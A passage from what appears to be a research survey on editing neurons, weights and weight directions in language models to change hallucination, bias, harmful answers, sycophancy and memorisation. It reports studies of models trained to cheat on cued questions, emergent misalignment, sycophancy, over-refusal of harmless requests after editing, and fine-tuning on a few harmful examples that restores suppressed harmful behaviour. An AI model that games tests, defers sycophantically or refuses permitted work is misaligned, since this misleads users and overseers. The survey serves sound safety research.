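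Gao and colleagues tested random neurons as predictors but did not scale them as a control, so it is unclear how much of the change any edit of this size would have caused. They also reported no test of general ability such as MMLU. Their only safeguard was to choose λ to maximise the sum of the classifier's accuracy and the model's TriviaQA performance with the selected neurons suppressed. This favours neurons that the model can lose without doing worse on TriviaQA, but it does not account for other abilities.

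General damage could therefore explain some of the result. A damaged model might read its prompt less well and so adopt less false information from it, or write nonsense instead of usable instructions for building a weapon. But damage should raise the other two rates, since a confused model would correct fewer false premises and abandon more correct answers. A fall in all four rates is hard to explain by damage alone, and is the study's best evidence that these neurons have a specific effect. Even so, Gao and colleagues concluded that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough for effective control.

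### Do the neurons change the number of wrong answers?

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, searched for H-Neurons separately in six domains: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and code vulnerabilities. They used five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and measured the classifiers by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one (0.5 is chance). The classifiers averaged 0.783 in the domain they were trained on and 0.563 in the others. In one model, a classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral judgement, which means it tended to give correct answers higher scores than wrong ones in that domain.

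They then scaled each domain's H-Neurons in three of the models, using 200 new questions per domain. Zeroing the neurons raised the hallucination rate by 0.0019, or about seven answers in 3,600. The p-value was 0.316, so a difference at least this large would occur about 32% of the time if the edit had no effect. Tripling the neurons' activations lowered the rate by 0.0006, and scaling random neurons barely changed it.

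Vaddi and Vaddi probably asked enough questions to detect an average change of even one percentage point. The difference they measured, 0.0019 with a p-value of 0.316, implies a standard error of about the same size and a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.6 percentage points. Opposite changes in different domains could still have cancelled out in the average.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, did find an effect on accuracy. They scaled nine neurons in Gemma 3 4B and seven in MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. Each test used 500 questions and five random seeds. The share of correct answers was:

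| Model and questions | Unedited | H-Neurons, α = 0 | H-Neurons, α = 2 | Random neurons in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, general knowledge | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

The drop at α = 0 was statistically significant in both models (p < 0.001 and p = 0.026), and Cavus and colleagues conclude that H-Neurons have a causal effect that random neurons do not reproduce. The table supports this only weakly. Their significance test compares the model with scaled H-Neurons to the unedited model, not to the one with scaled random neurons. In Gemma, scaling random neurons also lowered accuracy, by 1.4 points compared with 2.4 for H-Neurons. In MedGemma, it raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the change from scaling H-Neurons.

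The direction of the change is also odd, because both switching off the neurons and doubling them lowered accuracy. If the neurons cause false answers, switching them off should make a model more accurate, or at least no less so, and doubling them should have the opposite effect. The result looks more like a slight disturbance than control over hallucinations. Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test general abilities and so cannot rule out that the edit simply made the models a little worse.

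### One set of neurons among many

Cavus and colleagues also examined whether the classifier had found the neurons responsible for hallucinations or just one of many sets that predict them equally well. An L1 penalty is poorly suited to distinguishing these cases. Suppose two neurons always have the same CETT value, and the best prediction needs a total weight of 1 on that value. The L1 penalty is 1 whether the weights are (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.5, 0.5). When two neurons are almost identical, which one the classifier keeps depends on small chance variations in the training data. An L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of the weights, is 1 for (1, 0) but only 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5), so it spreads the weight across both neurons.

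Most of the selected neurons in Gemma had near-duplicates. Of 22 H-Neurons from three sets of questions, 19 had a correlation above 0.7, positive or negative, with at least one neuron that the classifier had left out. When Cavus and colleagues repeated the selection on resampled data, the overlap between two selections (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either) averaged between 0.45 and 0.69. When they replaced the L1 penalty with an L2 penalty, at most a quarter of the H-Neurons remained among the top-ranked neurons.

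No neuron was selected for all three sets of questions. Yet a classifier trained on general knowledge reached an AUROC of 0.868 on biomedical questions, so the signal carried over even though the selected neurons mostly differed. This is compatible with the poor transfer that Vaddi and Vaddi found, because their sets ranged from trivia to program code, while all three sets here consist of factual questions. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) likewise found a distributed and redundant signal in four open models answering medical questions. A classifier could detect it with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.86.

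Redundancy matters much more for editing than for prediction. A classifier needs only one neuron from each group of near-duplicates, but an edit may have to switch off the whole group, as with the six "an" neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. A set chosen to be as small as possible is therefore likely to leave out neurons that the edit would need. But two neurons with highly correlated activations can still have different output vectors, so one may not be able to replace the other.

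### Why the results differ

The most convincing explanation, which Vaddi and Vaddi also suggest, is that the studies measured different things. Gao and colleagues measured whether a model goes along with the user, while the two later studies counted wrong answers. If H-Neurons make a model answer when it should hold back, suppressing them should turn some false answers into "I don't know". Cavus and colleagues scored every explicit refusal as incorrect, so this improvement would not have raised their accuracy figures, and a refusal in place of a lucky guess would have lowered them. In most domains of Vaddi and Vaddi's test, the model chooses from a fixed set of answers, which leaves little room to decline. The lower accuracy in Gemma could therefore reflect either caution or damage.

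The studies also used different sets of neurons. In Gemma-3-4B, Gao and colleagues selected about 35 neurons (0.10 per thousand), while Cavus and colleagues scaled nine. Vaddi and Vaddi computed CETT without dividing by the length of the layer's output, which favours neurons in layers with large outputs. Because so many neurons are near-duplicates, such differences in method can easily change which ones are selected, and a smaller selection leaves more of the duplicates unchanged. These differences could explain why the later studies found weaker effects, but not why accuracy in Cavus and colleagues' models fell at both α = 0 and α = 2.

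Settling the question would require a study that scales one set of neurons in one model, counts false answers and refusals separately, repeats the edit with many random sets of neurons, and tests general ability. None of the three studies did all of this. So far there is good evidence that H-Neurons predict hallucinations, some evidence that they influence over-compliance, and no good evidence that turning them down makes a model's answers more accurate.

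### An edit that can push either way

An edit can also change a behaviour in the wrong direction. Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, looked for neurons that respond to the social group mentioned in a prompt. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "The Christian was applying for the job. The interviewer thought" and the same text with "Muslim". A neuron's BiasScore is

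BiasScore_i = average over all pairs of |m_i(prompt 1) − m_i(prompt 2)|,

where m_i is the neuron's mean activation over the tokens of a prompt. Martra and colleagues zeroed between one and 40 of the highest-scoring neurons. Even 40 is only 0.031% of the 131,072 feed-forward neurons in Llama-3.2-1B.

They measured the effect with BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes. In its ambiguous questions, the text does not contain enough information to settle the answer, so a model that picks a group anyway may be relying on a stereotype. In the clear questions, the text does settle the answer. A positive bias score means that the model leans towards the stereotype, and a negative score means that it leans the other way. The scores for religion were:

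| Model | Neurons zeroed | Bias on ambiguous questions | Bias on clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.33% | 3.74% |
| | 1 | 5.00% | 4.76% |
| | 5 | 3.67% | 4.63% |
| | 40 | 6.67% | 6.62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.00% | 3.84% |
| | 5 | 6.67% | 4.00% |
| | 20 | 1.50% | −1.67% |

In the smaller model, zeroing five neurons reduced one kind of bias and increased the other, and zeroing 40 increased both. In the larger model, zeroing 20 reduced bias on ambiguous questions by 4.5 points and reversed the direction of the bias on clear ones. Martra and colleagues did not zero random neurons for comparison, so doing that may have caused some of the smaller shifts too.

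The model's own writing also changed in both directions. Before the edit, Llama-3.2-1B wrote a story in which a police officer told a Black man "I'm going to shoot you". After Martra and colleagues zeroed the five neurons with the highest scores for race, the officer instead said he would have to search the man. The same edit added neighbours who "started to hate them" to a story about a Latino family moving into a neighbourhood. They picked these examples to illustrate the range of effects, so the examples do not show how common each effect is.

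The formula explains why this can happen. Suppose neurons P and Q both have a mean activation of 1 on the Christian prompt and 3 on the Muslim prompt, so both have a BiasScore of 2. For each unit of activation, P's output vector raises the model's score for a stereotyped continuation by 0.5, and Q's lowers it by 0.5. Changing "Christian" to "Muslim" adds 1 to that score through P and subtracts 1 through Q, so the two effects cancel. If only P is zeroed, the same change lowers the score by 1. If only Q is zeroed, it raises the score by 1, and if both are zeroed, the net effect is still zero. A list of the highest-scoring neurons can contain any mixture of the two types, and the mixture can change as the list grows. This would explain why turning down five neurons and turning down 40 had opposite effects on ambiguous questions.

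Martra and colleagues propose keeping the sign of the difference in future, using pairs in which one prompt is known to produce the biased answer. The sign alone would not separate P from Q, because both are more active on the Muslim prompt. Anyone editing the model also has to know how a neuron's output affects the answer, which attribution methods try to estimate. Martra and colleagues cite *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers* (Voria, Openja and colleagues, 2026), which used one such method, integrated gradients, on BERT, an older type of language model. Zeroing the one to three neurons it identified for each stereotype consistently made the model less confident in the stereotyped completion.

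H-Neurons have the same problem. CETT is a length, so a positive weight in the classifier means only that the neuron contributes more when the answer is false, not which answer it pushes the model towards. A neuron that pushes the model towards "I don't know", but too weakly to change the answer, could also get a positive weight. Zeroing such neurons along with those that push towards false answers could leave the number of false answers almost unchanged, as in Vaddi and Vaddi's test.

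Even an edit with the right sign may work only in the setting used to choose the neurons. *Breaking Down Bias* reports that pruning neurons can reduce racial bias without much increase in abnormal output, but that pruning aimed at bias in financial decisions worked poorly for bias in commercial transactions. Edits aimed at one kind of bias also affected another in Martra and colleagues' experiment. When they zeroed five neurons chosen for age bias in Salamandra-2B, a model with extensive training in Spanish, the bias score for religion on ambiguous Spanish questions moved from −9.72% to −14.81%.

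Martra and colleagues report that Llama-3.2-1B kept an average of 99.49% of its general capability. The average covers 20 retention values, from four edits and five tests, and the lowest was 97.93%. But each of the four edits removed only five or 20 neurons. They did not test general capability after the two edits with the greatest effect on the religion scores, which were the 40-neuron edit and the 20-neuron edit that reversed the score in the larger model. Retention can also make losses look small when a model starts close to chance. The unedited 1B model scored 32.0% on MMLU, so it could fall to the 25% expected from guessing and still have a retention of 78%.

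## Can a behaviour be removed by zeroing a few single weights, and does it stay removed?

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026), zeroing about one weight in 100,000, or fewer, made three open models much less likely to give harmful answers in most tests. The paper's method, Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning (B-TAP), makes finer edits than neuron pruning because it zeroes single weights in the attention and feed-forward matrices and leaves the rest of each neuron in place. Unlike BiasScore and CETT, which rank neurons, its score also shows which way a weight pushes the model.

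### A score with a sign

The method needs harmful requests together with harmful answers to them. For each pair, the loss is

L = −log p(answer | request),

where p is the probability that the model gives that answer. To suppress the answer, an editor has to raise the loss.

Zeroing each weight in turn and measuring the loss again would take billions of runs, so B-TAP uses the gradient to estimate the result. For a weight w, the gradient ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as w increases. Zeroing the weight changes it by −w, so

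L(0) ≈ L(w) − w × ∂L/∂w.

This is a first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the loss as a straight line between w and zero. The B-TAP score is the product

I(w) = w × ∂L/∂w,

so zeroing the weight changes the loss by about −I(w). One pass forwards and backwards through the model gives the gradient for every weight at once. Three invented weights show why the sign matters:

| Weight | Value | Gradient | Score | Estimated change in loss if zeroed |
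|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.04 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| B | −0.2 | 0.10 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.04 | +0.02 | −0.02 |

A and B both support the harmful answer, although they have opposite signs. Zeroing both raises the loss by about 0.04, which makes the answer about 4% less likely. C works against the harmful answer, so zeroing it makes the answer more likely. All three would rank equally by absolute value, and removing them all would halve the benefit. B-TAP removes only weights with negative scores. When Orgad and colleagues removed weights with large positive scores instead, the models became more harmful.

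The estimate can be wrong because the loss is not a straight line. If the loss were 1 + 2(w − 0.5)² and w were 0.5, the gradient and the score would both be zero, yet zeroing w would raise the loss from 1 to 1.5. The score also estimates the effect of removing one weight at a time, whereas B-TAP removes tens of thousands together. The editor therefore has to test the edited model to find out whether the selection worked.

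### Protecting weights that other abilities need

To score the weights, Orgad and colleagues used 412 requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, with answers from a version of each model that no longer refused. The preservation set was 412 harmless instructions and answers from the Alpaca dataset. On this set they ranked weights by the absolute value of the score, to protect any weight with a strong influence in either direction.

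B-TAP ranks weights by their importance on the harmful answers and takes the top fraction q as candidates. It also ranks them by their importance on the harmless answers and protects the top fraction p. It then zeroes every candidate that is not protected. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, q was 0.004% and p was 0.07%. Selective pruning divides one importance by the other, so a weight's importance on the preservation set always affects its score. In B-TAP, a weight that just misses the protected group gets no protection.

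The final edits removed roughly 0.0005% to 0.001% of all parameters. For Llama this is 40,000 to 80,000 weights, about as many as in three to seven neurons. These counts imply that well over half of Llama's candidate weights were protected from removal, so most of the weights that best supported harmful answers were also important for harmless ones.

Orgad and colleagues chose p and q for each model using 100 further AdvBench requests and TriviaQA, the general-knowledge test. They picked the setting with the best TriviaQA accuracy among those that brought harmfulness below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. If no setting did, they picked the least harmful one that lost no more than a tenth of the model's TriviaQA accuracy. A small loss on TriviaQA is therefore partly a result of this selection, so other tests are better evidence of side effects.

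### How much harmful behaviour remains?

The main tests used separate requests covering adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violations. An automatic classifier, StrongREJECT, scored each answer's harmfulness from 0 to 1. The score depends on whether the model complies and on how specific and relevant the answer is, so nonsense scores low. The table shows average scores before and after the edit for three instruction-tuned models. The tests with very long prompts used requests from a different collection.

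| Test condition | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests in English | 0.026 → 0.004 | 0.088 → 0.011 | 0.095 → 0.013 |
| Multilingual adversarial prompts | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| Very long adversarial prompts | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |

The edit almost eliminated harmful answers in most of these tests, but the edited Llama kept more than half of its original score on very long prompts. At one shorter prompt length, it scored slightly higher than the original model (0.245 against 0.218).

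A lower harmfulness score could mean that the edited models refuse more, so the hardest test combined adversarial prompts with models whose refusals had already been disabled. The edited models scored 0.35 (Llama), 0.13 (Qwen 14B) and 0.46 (Qwen 32B). The unedited Llama scored 0.67, so about half of its harmfulness remained after the edit. The closest figures for the unedited Qwen models are 0.64 and 0.66, on AdvBench requests. By that comparison, the edit removed most of the harmfulness from the 14B model but only about a third from the 32B model.

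On the AdvBench requests, reductions in the same condition reached 82% to 95%, while TriviaQA scores fell by at most 5 percentage points. These figures come from the best setting in a range, and the requests come from the same collection used to score the weights, so the results on separate requests are a better guide to what an editor can expect.

When the edited models could not refuse, they often produced broken text. Asked about poisoning someone's food, the edited Qwen 14B repeated a single letter. The damage to this model was concentrated on harmful topics. The average coherence of its answers to harmful requests fell from 0.96 to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the coherence of its TriviaQA answers barely changed (0.94 to 0.93).

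Two controls support the choice of weights. In the first, Orgad and colleagues zeroed random weights, matching the real edit in the number taken from each matrix and in the weights' sizes. Over three random draws, this changed neither harmfulness nor general ability. This shows that not just any edit this small would have worked, but it is a weak test because a random weight is usually unimportant. The second control kept the top-ranked candidates and removed those ranked just below them. This also reduced harmfulness, though less than the real edit did, and in Llama it damaged instruction following more than the real edit did.

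The weights were also shared between kinds of harm. Zeroing weights chosen only from malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The weights were spread across many layers. In the hardest test, zeroing only the selected weights in a block of 16 of Llama's 32 layers worked as well as the full edit, but no tested block of eight layers did. In the Qwen models, even zeroing the selected weights in half the layers did not match the full edit.

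### When does the method work?

Safety training seems to make harmful behaviour easier to separate from other abilities. With at most 5 points lost on TriviaQA, the best edit reduced harmfulness by 92% in the instruction-tuned Llama and by 48% in the version without that training. OLMo-3-7B is an open model with published checkpoints from different stages of training. In the hardest test, with at most 10 points lost on TriviaQA, editing reduced harmfulness by 39% in the checkpoint from after supervised fine-tuning and by 94% in the one from after the later stage of direct preference optimisation.

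Orgad and colleagues conclude that safety training concentrates the ability to answer harmful requests in fewer weights. But the later checkpoints have also had more training of every kind, and the researchers acknowledge that only a controlled experiment could separate the effect of safety training from the effect of more training overall.

Model size may also matter. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, could not lose its harmful answers without losing general ability too. The 7B version could, but with significant drawbacks, and the 14B and 32B versions did best. This trend comes from one model family on a milder test. In the hardest test, the 32B model kept more of its harmfulness than the 14B model, so the results give little basis for predicting how much larger models would behave.

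The method also does not work for every ability. To try to remove factual knowledge, Orgad and colleagues used the models' own correct and incorrect TriviaQA answers to choose which weights to zero. In all three models, the ability to produce harmful answers fell roughly in proportion to factual accuracy. They could not find a small set of weights that mattered for facts and little else. Attempts to remove a behaviour that draws on general knowledge may face the same problem.

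### What did the edited models lose?

Orgad and colleagues tested the edited models on 17 benchmarks covering reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, code and instruction following. MMLU was one of them. They describe general ability as largely intact, with the largest loss on instruction following, but show the full set of results only as a chart. They give exact figures for some general measures and for several tests close to the edited behaviour:

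| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA accuracy | 68% → 64% | 69% → 65% |
| Mean accuracy on standard language tests | 63% → 58% | 66% → 62% |
| Perplexity on ordinary text | 6.8 → 7.1 | 5.2 → 5.6 |
| Harmless requests judged harmful | 2% → 32% | 0% → 8% |
| Refusals to explain why a request is harmful | 50% → 100% | 1% → 99% |
| Refusals of harmless financial questions | 2.3% → 70.1% | 0% → 1.4% |

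If the mean covers the six reasoning tests in the study, Llama's fall from 63% to 58% removed about a fifth of its lead over guessing. Three of the tests have two options and three usually have four, so guessing would score about 37.5%, and the lead shrank from 25.5 points to 20.5.

The losses are much larger on tasks closer to the target behaviour. Orgad and colleagues wrote harmless questions about finance because models learn to refuse some requests in that area, such as those about insider trading. Llama gave long answers to 86% of these questions before the edit and 12% after. The Qwen models still answered about 90%, but the 14B version now began 73% of its responses with an apology and the 32B version 46%, which neither had done before. The edit evidently removed weights that normally suppress refusal, which may also explain the loss on instruction following.

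Orgad and colleagues argue that the edited models can still recognise and explain harm, which is partly true. When they bypassed the refusals, Llama's explanations scored 4.2 out of 5, compared with 4.6 before the edit, and it still identified every harmful request but judged nearly a third of harmless ones harmful. Their combined measure fell only from about 98% to 84% because it averages the success rates on harmful and harmless requests. In normal use, the edited models refused nearly every request for an explanation.

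### Emergent misalignment

B-TAP can also be used before a behaviour appears. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad answer starts misbehaving on unrelated questions. For example, a model trained to give bad medical advice may suggest that a woman fed up with her husband steal from him.

Orgad and colleagues used three sets of 6,000 examples each, containing bad medical advice, advice that encourages dangerous sports, and risky financial advice. For each set, they fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples and recorded its answers to the other 1,000 prompts. They used those answers to score the weights, zeroed the selected weights in the original model, and then fine-tuned the edited model on the same 5,000 examples. An answer counted as emergent misalignment only if a judge model, GPT-4o, rated it misaligned, coherent and unrelated to the training topic.

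The edit reduced emergent misalignment in all three models and on all three topics. Zeroing weights chosen from one topic often reduced it on another, while zeroing random weights did not. Zeroing the weights chosen for harmful answers reduced it only occasionally, which suggests that emergent misalignment depends largely on different weights.

The edited models still learned to give bad advice on the training topic about as well as the unedited ones, so the edits limited how far the bad behaviour spread without stopping the models from learning. In some cases, though, the edits weakened other abilities. After an edit based on the sports examples, Qwen 14B did significantly worse at programming, which has no obvious connection to sport.

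### Does the suppression survive further training?

A zeroed weight can change again as soon as someone trains the model, and other weights can take over its function. People often fine-tune open models, so a behaviour may come back even if nobody intends it to. Weight edits can also remove a model's safeguards.

Orgad and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning edited and unedited models on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave them plain harmful requests:

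| Model | Unedited, then trained | Edited, then trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.300 | 0.036 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.204 | 0.083 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.224 | 0.153 |

The edited models stayed less harmful than the unedited ones, but the advantage ranged from 88% in Llama to 32% in the largest model. Before harmless training, the unedited Qwen 32B scored 0.095 on plain English requests and the edited one scored 0.013. After the training, the edited model was more harmful than the unedited model had been before it.

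Fine-tuning on just 30 harmful examples restored much of the behaviour in all three models, but StrongREJECT tended to overstate the recovery. In one test, an unedited Llama asked to design a tool for writing fake reviews gave a full specification and scored 0.95. An edited Llama gave a single descriptive sentence and still scored 0.81. A second judge, which rated how useful each answer would be to a malicious user, gave the edited models lower scores overall. So the edit made the behaviour somewhat harder to restore, but the knowledge behind it was still in the model.

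### How durable is suppression by training?

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about whether suppression lasts. It compares only training methods, not direct weight edits, so it cannot show whether zeroing weights suppresses a behaviour for longer than fine-tuning does. It does give an idea of how quickly suppressed behaviours return.

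In the first experiment, He and colleagues trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions. The prompt contained a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as a claim that an expert had chosen option E, and the models learned to give that answer. The researchers then used 1,000 questions with such cues to suppress the cheating. Their main measure, taken on 200 new questions, was the exploit rate, the share of questions that the model answers correctly without the cue but changes to the cued wrong answer with it.

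They compared five main methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on correct answers.
- Gradient ascent trains it to make the cheating answers less likely.
- GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, has the model write several answers to each question and favours those that score above the group's average.
- Prefix-SFT gives the model the beginning of a cheating answer and trains it on a fixed correction.
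- PEARL, the study's own method, adds such beginnings to GRPO and rewards the model for finding its own way back to a correct answer.

GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had an exploit rate of 26.1% originally and 70.3% after it was trained to cheat. The next table shows the rate after suppression, and then after further training on either more cheating examples or 6,000 unrelated reasoning problems.

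| Method | After suppression | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 reasoning problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| Prefix-SFT | 8.4% | 9.5% | 35.4% | not reported |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

After training on 500 cheating examples, the suppression still seemed to hold with all four methods. After 2,000, three of the models cheated more than the original model had. A short durability test can therefore make suppression look more lasting than it is. Training on the reasoning problems also brought back some of the cheating, although those problems contained no cheating.

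PEARL was the most durable method in this table, but on the smaller Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning held up better after 2,000 cheating examples. Further training can also weaken a bad behaviour as well as restore it. GRPO alone failed on Qwen3-4B, leaving an exploit rate of 74.8%, but training on the reasoning problems then brought the rate down to 5.2%.

After gradient ascent, Qwen3-4B rarely chose the planted answer because it had almost stopped giving usable answers to questions with cues. Its exploit rate was the lowest of any method, at 0.6%, but it answered only 0.7% of these questions correctly, compared with 45.6% after supervised fine-tuning.

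The second experiment used emergent misalignment in GPT-OSS-20B. He and colleagues fine-tuned the model on insecure code until 29.5% of its answers to eight open questions were misaligned. No single cue triggered this behaviour, so they suppressed it with 500 general examples of safe advice. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the rate to 3.8%, but further training on 18,000 examples of insecure code raised it to 14.8%. When a short round of supervised training was followed by GRPO, the rate fell to 3.2% and then rose to 6.3% after the insecure-code training. With PEARL in place of GRPO, it fell to 1.0% and rose to 1.7%. Training on the reasoning problems did not bring the behaviour back.

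PEARL had two advantages in this comparison. It generated up to three times as many practice answers as GRPO, and the model that scored its answers during training, GPT-4o-mini, also judged the results. When He and colleagues had GRPO generate as many answers as PEARL, GRPO's misalignment rate after 18,000 examples was 1.5%, compared with 0.1% for PEARL. PEARL also had the lowest rates when three other models judged the results. The extra practice explains part of the difference, but practising recovery from a bad start also seems to help.

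Someone who zeroes weights could run the same tests afterwards. The two studies are not directly comparable because they use different models, behaviours and training data, but both show that a low rate of the behaviour immediately after suppression is a poor predictor of its rate after further training.

### Training only selected neurons

Another approach chooses a small part of the model, as a weight edit does, but then trains only the weights in that part instead of setting them to zero. O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, used it to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to defer to the user without good reason. The model can learn a better answer this way, but the method needs examples of good answers and a training run.

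O'Brien and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to turn the internal activations of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B into features and trained a linear classifier to distinguish sycophantic from non-sycophantic answers. They then translated the classifier's weights back into the model's own coordinates and selected those with the largest values, about 3% of the total. During fine-tuning, they set the gradients of all other feed-forward weights to zero, so that only the selected part could change, and added a penalty for departing from the original model's outputs.

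The selected units are called neurons, but they appear to be coordinates of the residual stream rather than hidden units, because the translated weights form a vector with the same shape as the feed-forward layer's input. The selected units may also predict sycophancy without causing it, but training can partly make up for a poor choice of units, since it adjusts the selected weights until the answers improve.

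On three sets of questions, O'Brien and colleagues measured how often the model preferred the sycophantic answer to a neutral one:

| Questions about | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language processing | 91.3% → 50.0% | 98.6% → 83.4% |
| Philosophy | 90.4% → 50.2% | 98.7% → 60.8% |
| Politics | 50.2% → 79.6% | 74.2% → 86.1% |

In both models, sycophancy fell on two sets and rose on the third, politics, although the paper's summary lists politics among the improvements. The smaller model's scores of about 50% are also hard to interpret, because a model that picks between two answers at random would score 50%, and one that no longer defers to the user should score well below that. On a separate benchmark, both models copied the user's position less than before but accepted delusional statements slightly more.

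Training only a few units should in principle protect the model's other abilities, but O'Brien and colleagues report no test of general ability to confirm this. They warn that it is easy to overtrain so few units and cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had learned earlier. They also did not test whether the reductions survive further training.

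## Can an edit remove a direction in the weights instead of whole neurons?

Neurons and single weights are convenient to edit because a model's file stores weights neuron by neuron, but a behaviour may instead correspond to a direction, which is a fixed combination of many numbers in the residual stream or in a weight matrix. An edit can subtract the part of the weights that lies along that direction and leave the rest of each neuron in place.

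Suppose a neuron has the output vector d = (2, 1), and the unwanted behaviour corresponds to the direction u = (0.6, 0.8), which has a length of 1. The amount of d along u is u·d = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting that part gives

d′ = d − (u·d) u = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6).

Researchers call this projecting out u. The neuron now adds nothing along u, but as much as before at right angles to u. Zeroing the neuron would have removed both contributions. To do the same for a whole layer, an editor replaces W_down with W_down − u uᵀ W_down.

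The edit can still damage useful features. A feature that points along (1, 0) received 2 units from this neuron before the edit and receives 0.8 after it. In the pentagon from Elhage and colleagues' toy model, switching off the vertical neuron is the same as projecting out the top feature, so a direction edit would do the same damage there. A real model has far more dimensions, where two random directions are almost at right angles. A feature whose cosine with u is 0.1 keeps 99.5% of its length after the edit.

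An edit can also be selective about inputs. Adding a multiple of the rank-one matrix u vᵀ to a weight matrix changes the output along u only for inputs with a component along v. The methods differ mainly in how they choose u and v.

### Which directions does memorised text use?

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, removed directions from a model's weights to stop it from reciting its training text. Their edit keeps the directions that matter for most text and removes the rest, on the theory that recitation depends on them. They judge how much a direction matters by the curvature of the loss along it. The loss is sharply curved if a small change to the weights along that direction makes the model's predictions much worse, and flat if the change makes little difference.

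Exact curvature would require a table with a row and a column for every weight, so Merullo and colleagues use an approximation called K-FAC. They ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model. For each weight matrix W, they recorded the vector a that goes into W at each position, and the gradient g of the loss with respect to the vector that comes out. They then computed two covariance matrices:

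A = average of a aᵀ, and G = average of g gᵀ.

A describes which input directions tend to be large, and G describes which output directions affect the loss most. Each matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors, and each eigenvector has an eigenvalue that gives its strength. Let v_j be the eigenvectors of A, with eigenvalues μ_j, and u_i the eigenvectors of G, with eigenvalues λ_i. If these eigenvectors form the columns of U_A and U_G, the weights in the new coordinates are

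C = U_Gᵀ W U_A.

The entry C_ij measures how strongly W maps the input direction v_j to the output direction u_i. Rotating C back recovers W, so this step does not change the weights.

The approximate curvature of each pair (i, j) is λ_i μ_j, which is large only if the input direction is often active and the output direction affects the loss. The editor keeps the pairs with the largest products until they account for a chosen share of the total, sets the other entries of C to zero, and rotates the result back into ordinary weights. With λ = (4, 1) and μ = (9, 1), for example, the four products are 36, 9, 4 and 1, which add up to 50. To keep 90% of the curvature, the editor keeps the pairs with products 36 and 9 and removes the other two. The size of C_ij doesn't affect the selection, so the edit can remove a large component if typical text makes little use of it.

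Memorised text can lie in the flat directions because curvature is averaged over many passages, and each passage has its own sharp direction. Earlier research had found that the loss on a single memorised passage is sharply curved, since a small change to the weights is enough to spoil the recitation. Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 passages, each with a curvature of 100 along its own direction and zero along the other passages' directions, and that all 1,000 have a curvature of 5 along a direction used for grammar. Averaged over the passages, the grammar direction still has a curvature of 5, while each passage's own direction has a curvature of 0.1 and so looks fifty times flatter.

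Measurements on OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data, fit this explanation. At the input to the feed-forward part of layer 22, memorised passages activated the flattest half of the directions 23.1% more strongly than ordinary text did, while ordinary text activated the most curved tenth 26% more strongly.

Merullo and colleagues also tested the idea on an image classifier, where they could control what the model memorised. They gave 10% of the training images random labels, which the model could learn only by memorising them. After the edit, the model reproduced 3.5% of these labels, down from 81.6%, and gave the true label for 66.5% of the mislabelled images, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

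### How much recitation does the edit remove?

Merullo and colleagues edited W_gate and W_up in layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, keeping 60% of the curvature. They gave the model 64 tokens from passages in its training data and checked whether it continued with the next 48 exactly. In a second test, the model had to supply the last eight tokens of famous historical quotations.

They compared the edit with BalancedSubnet, a method that trains a mask to select individual feed-forward weights for removal. The training raises the loss on known memorised passages while keeping it low on other text. They also compared it with a simpler edit based on singular value decomposition (SVD), which ranks the components of a weight matrix by size and needs no text.

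| Edit | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| SVD edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

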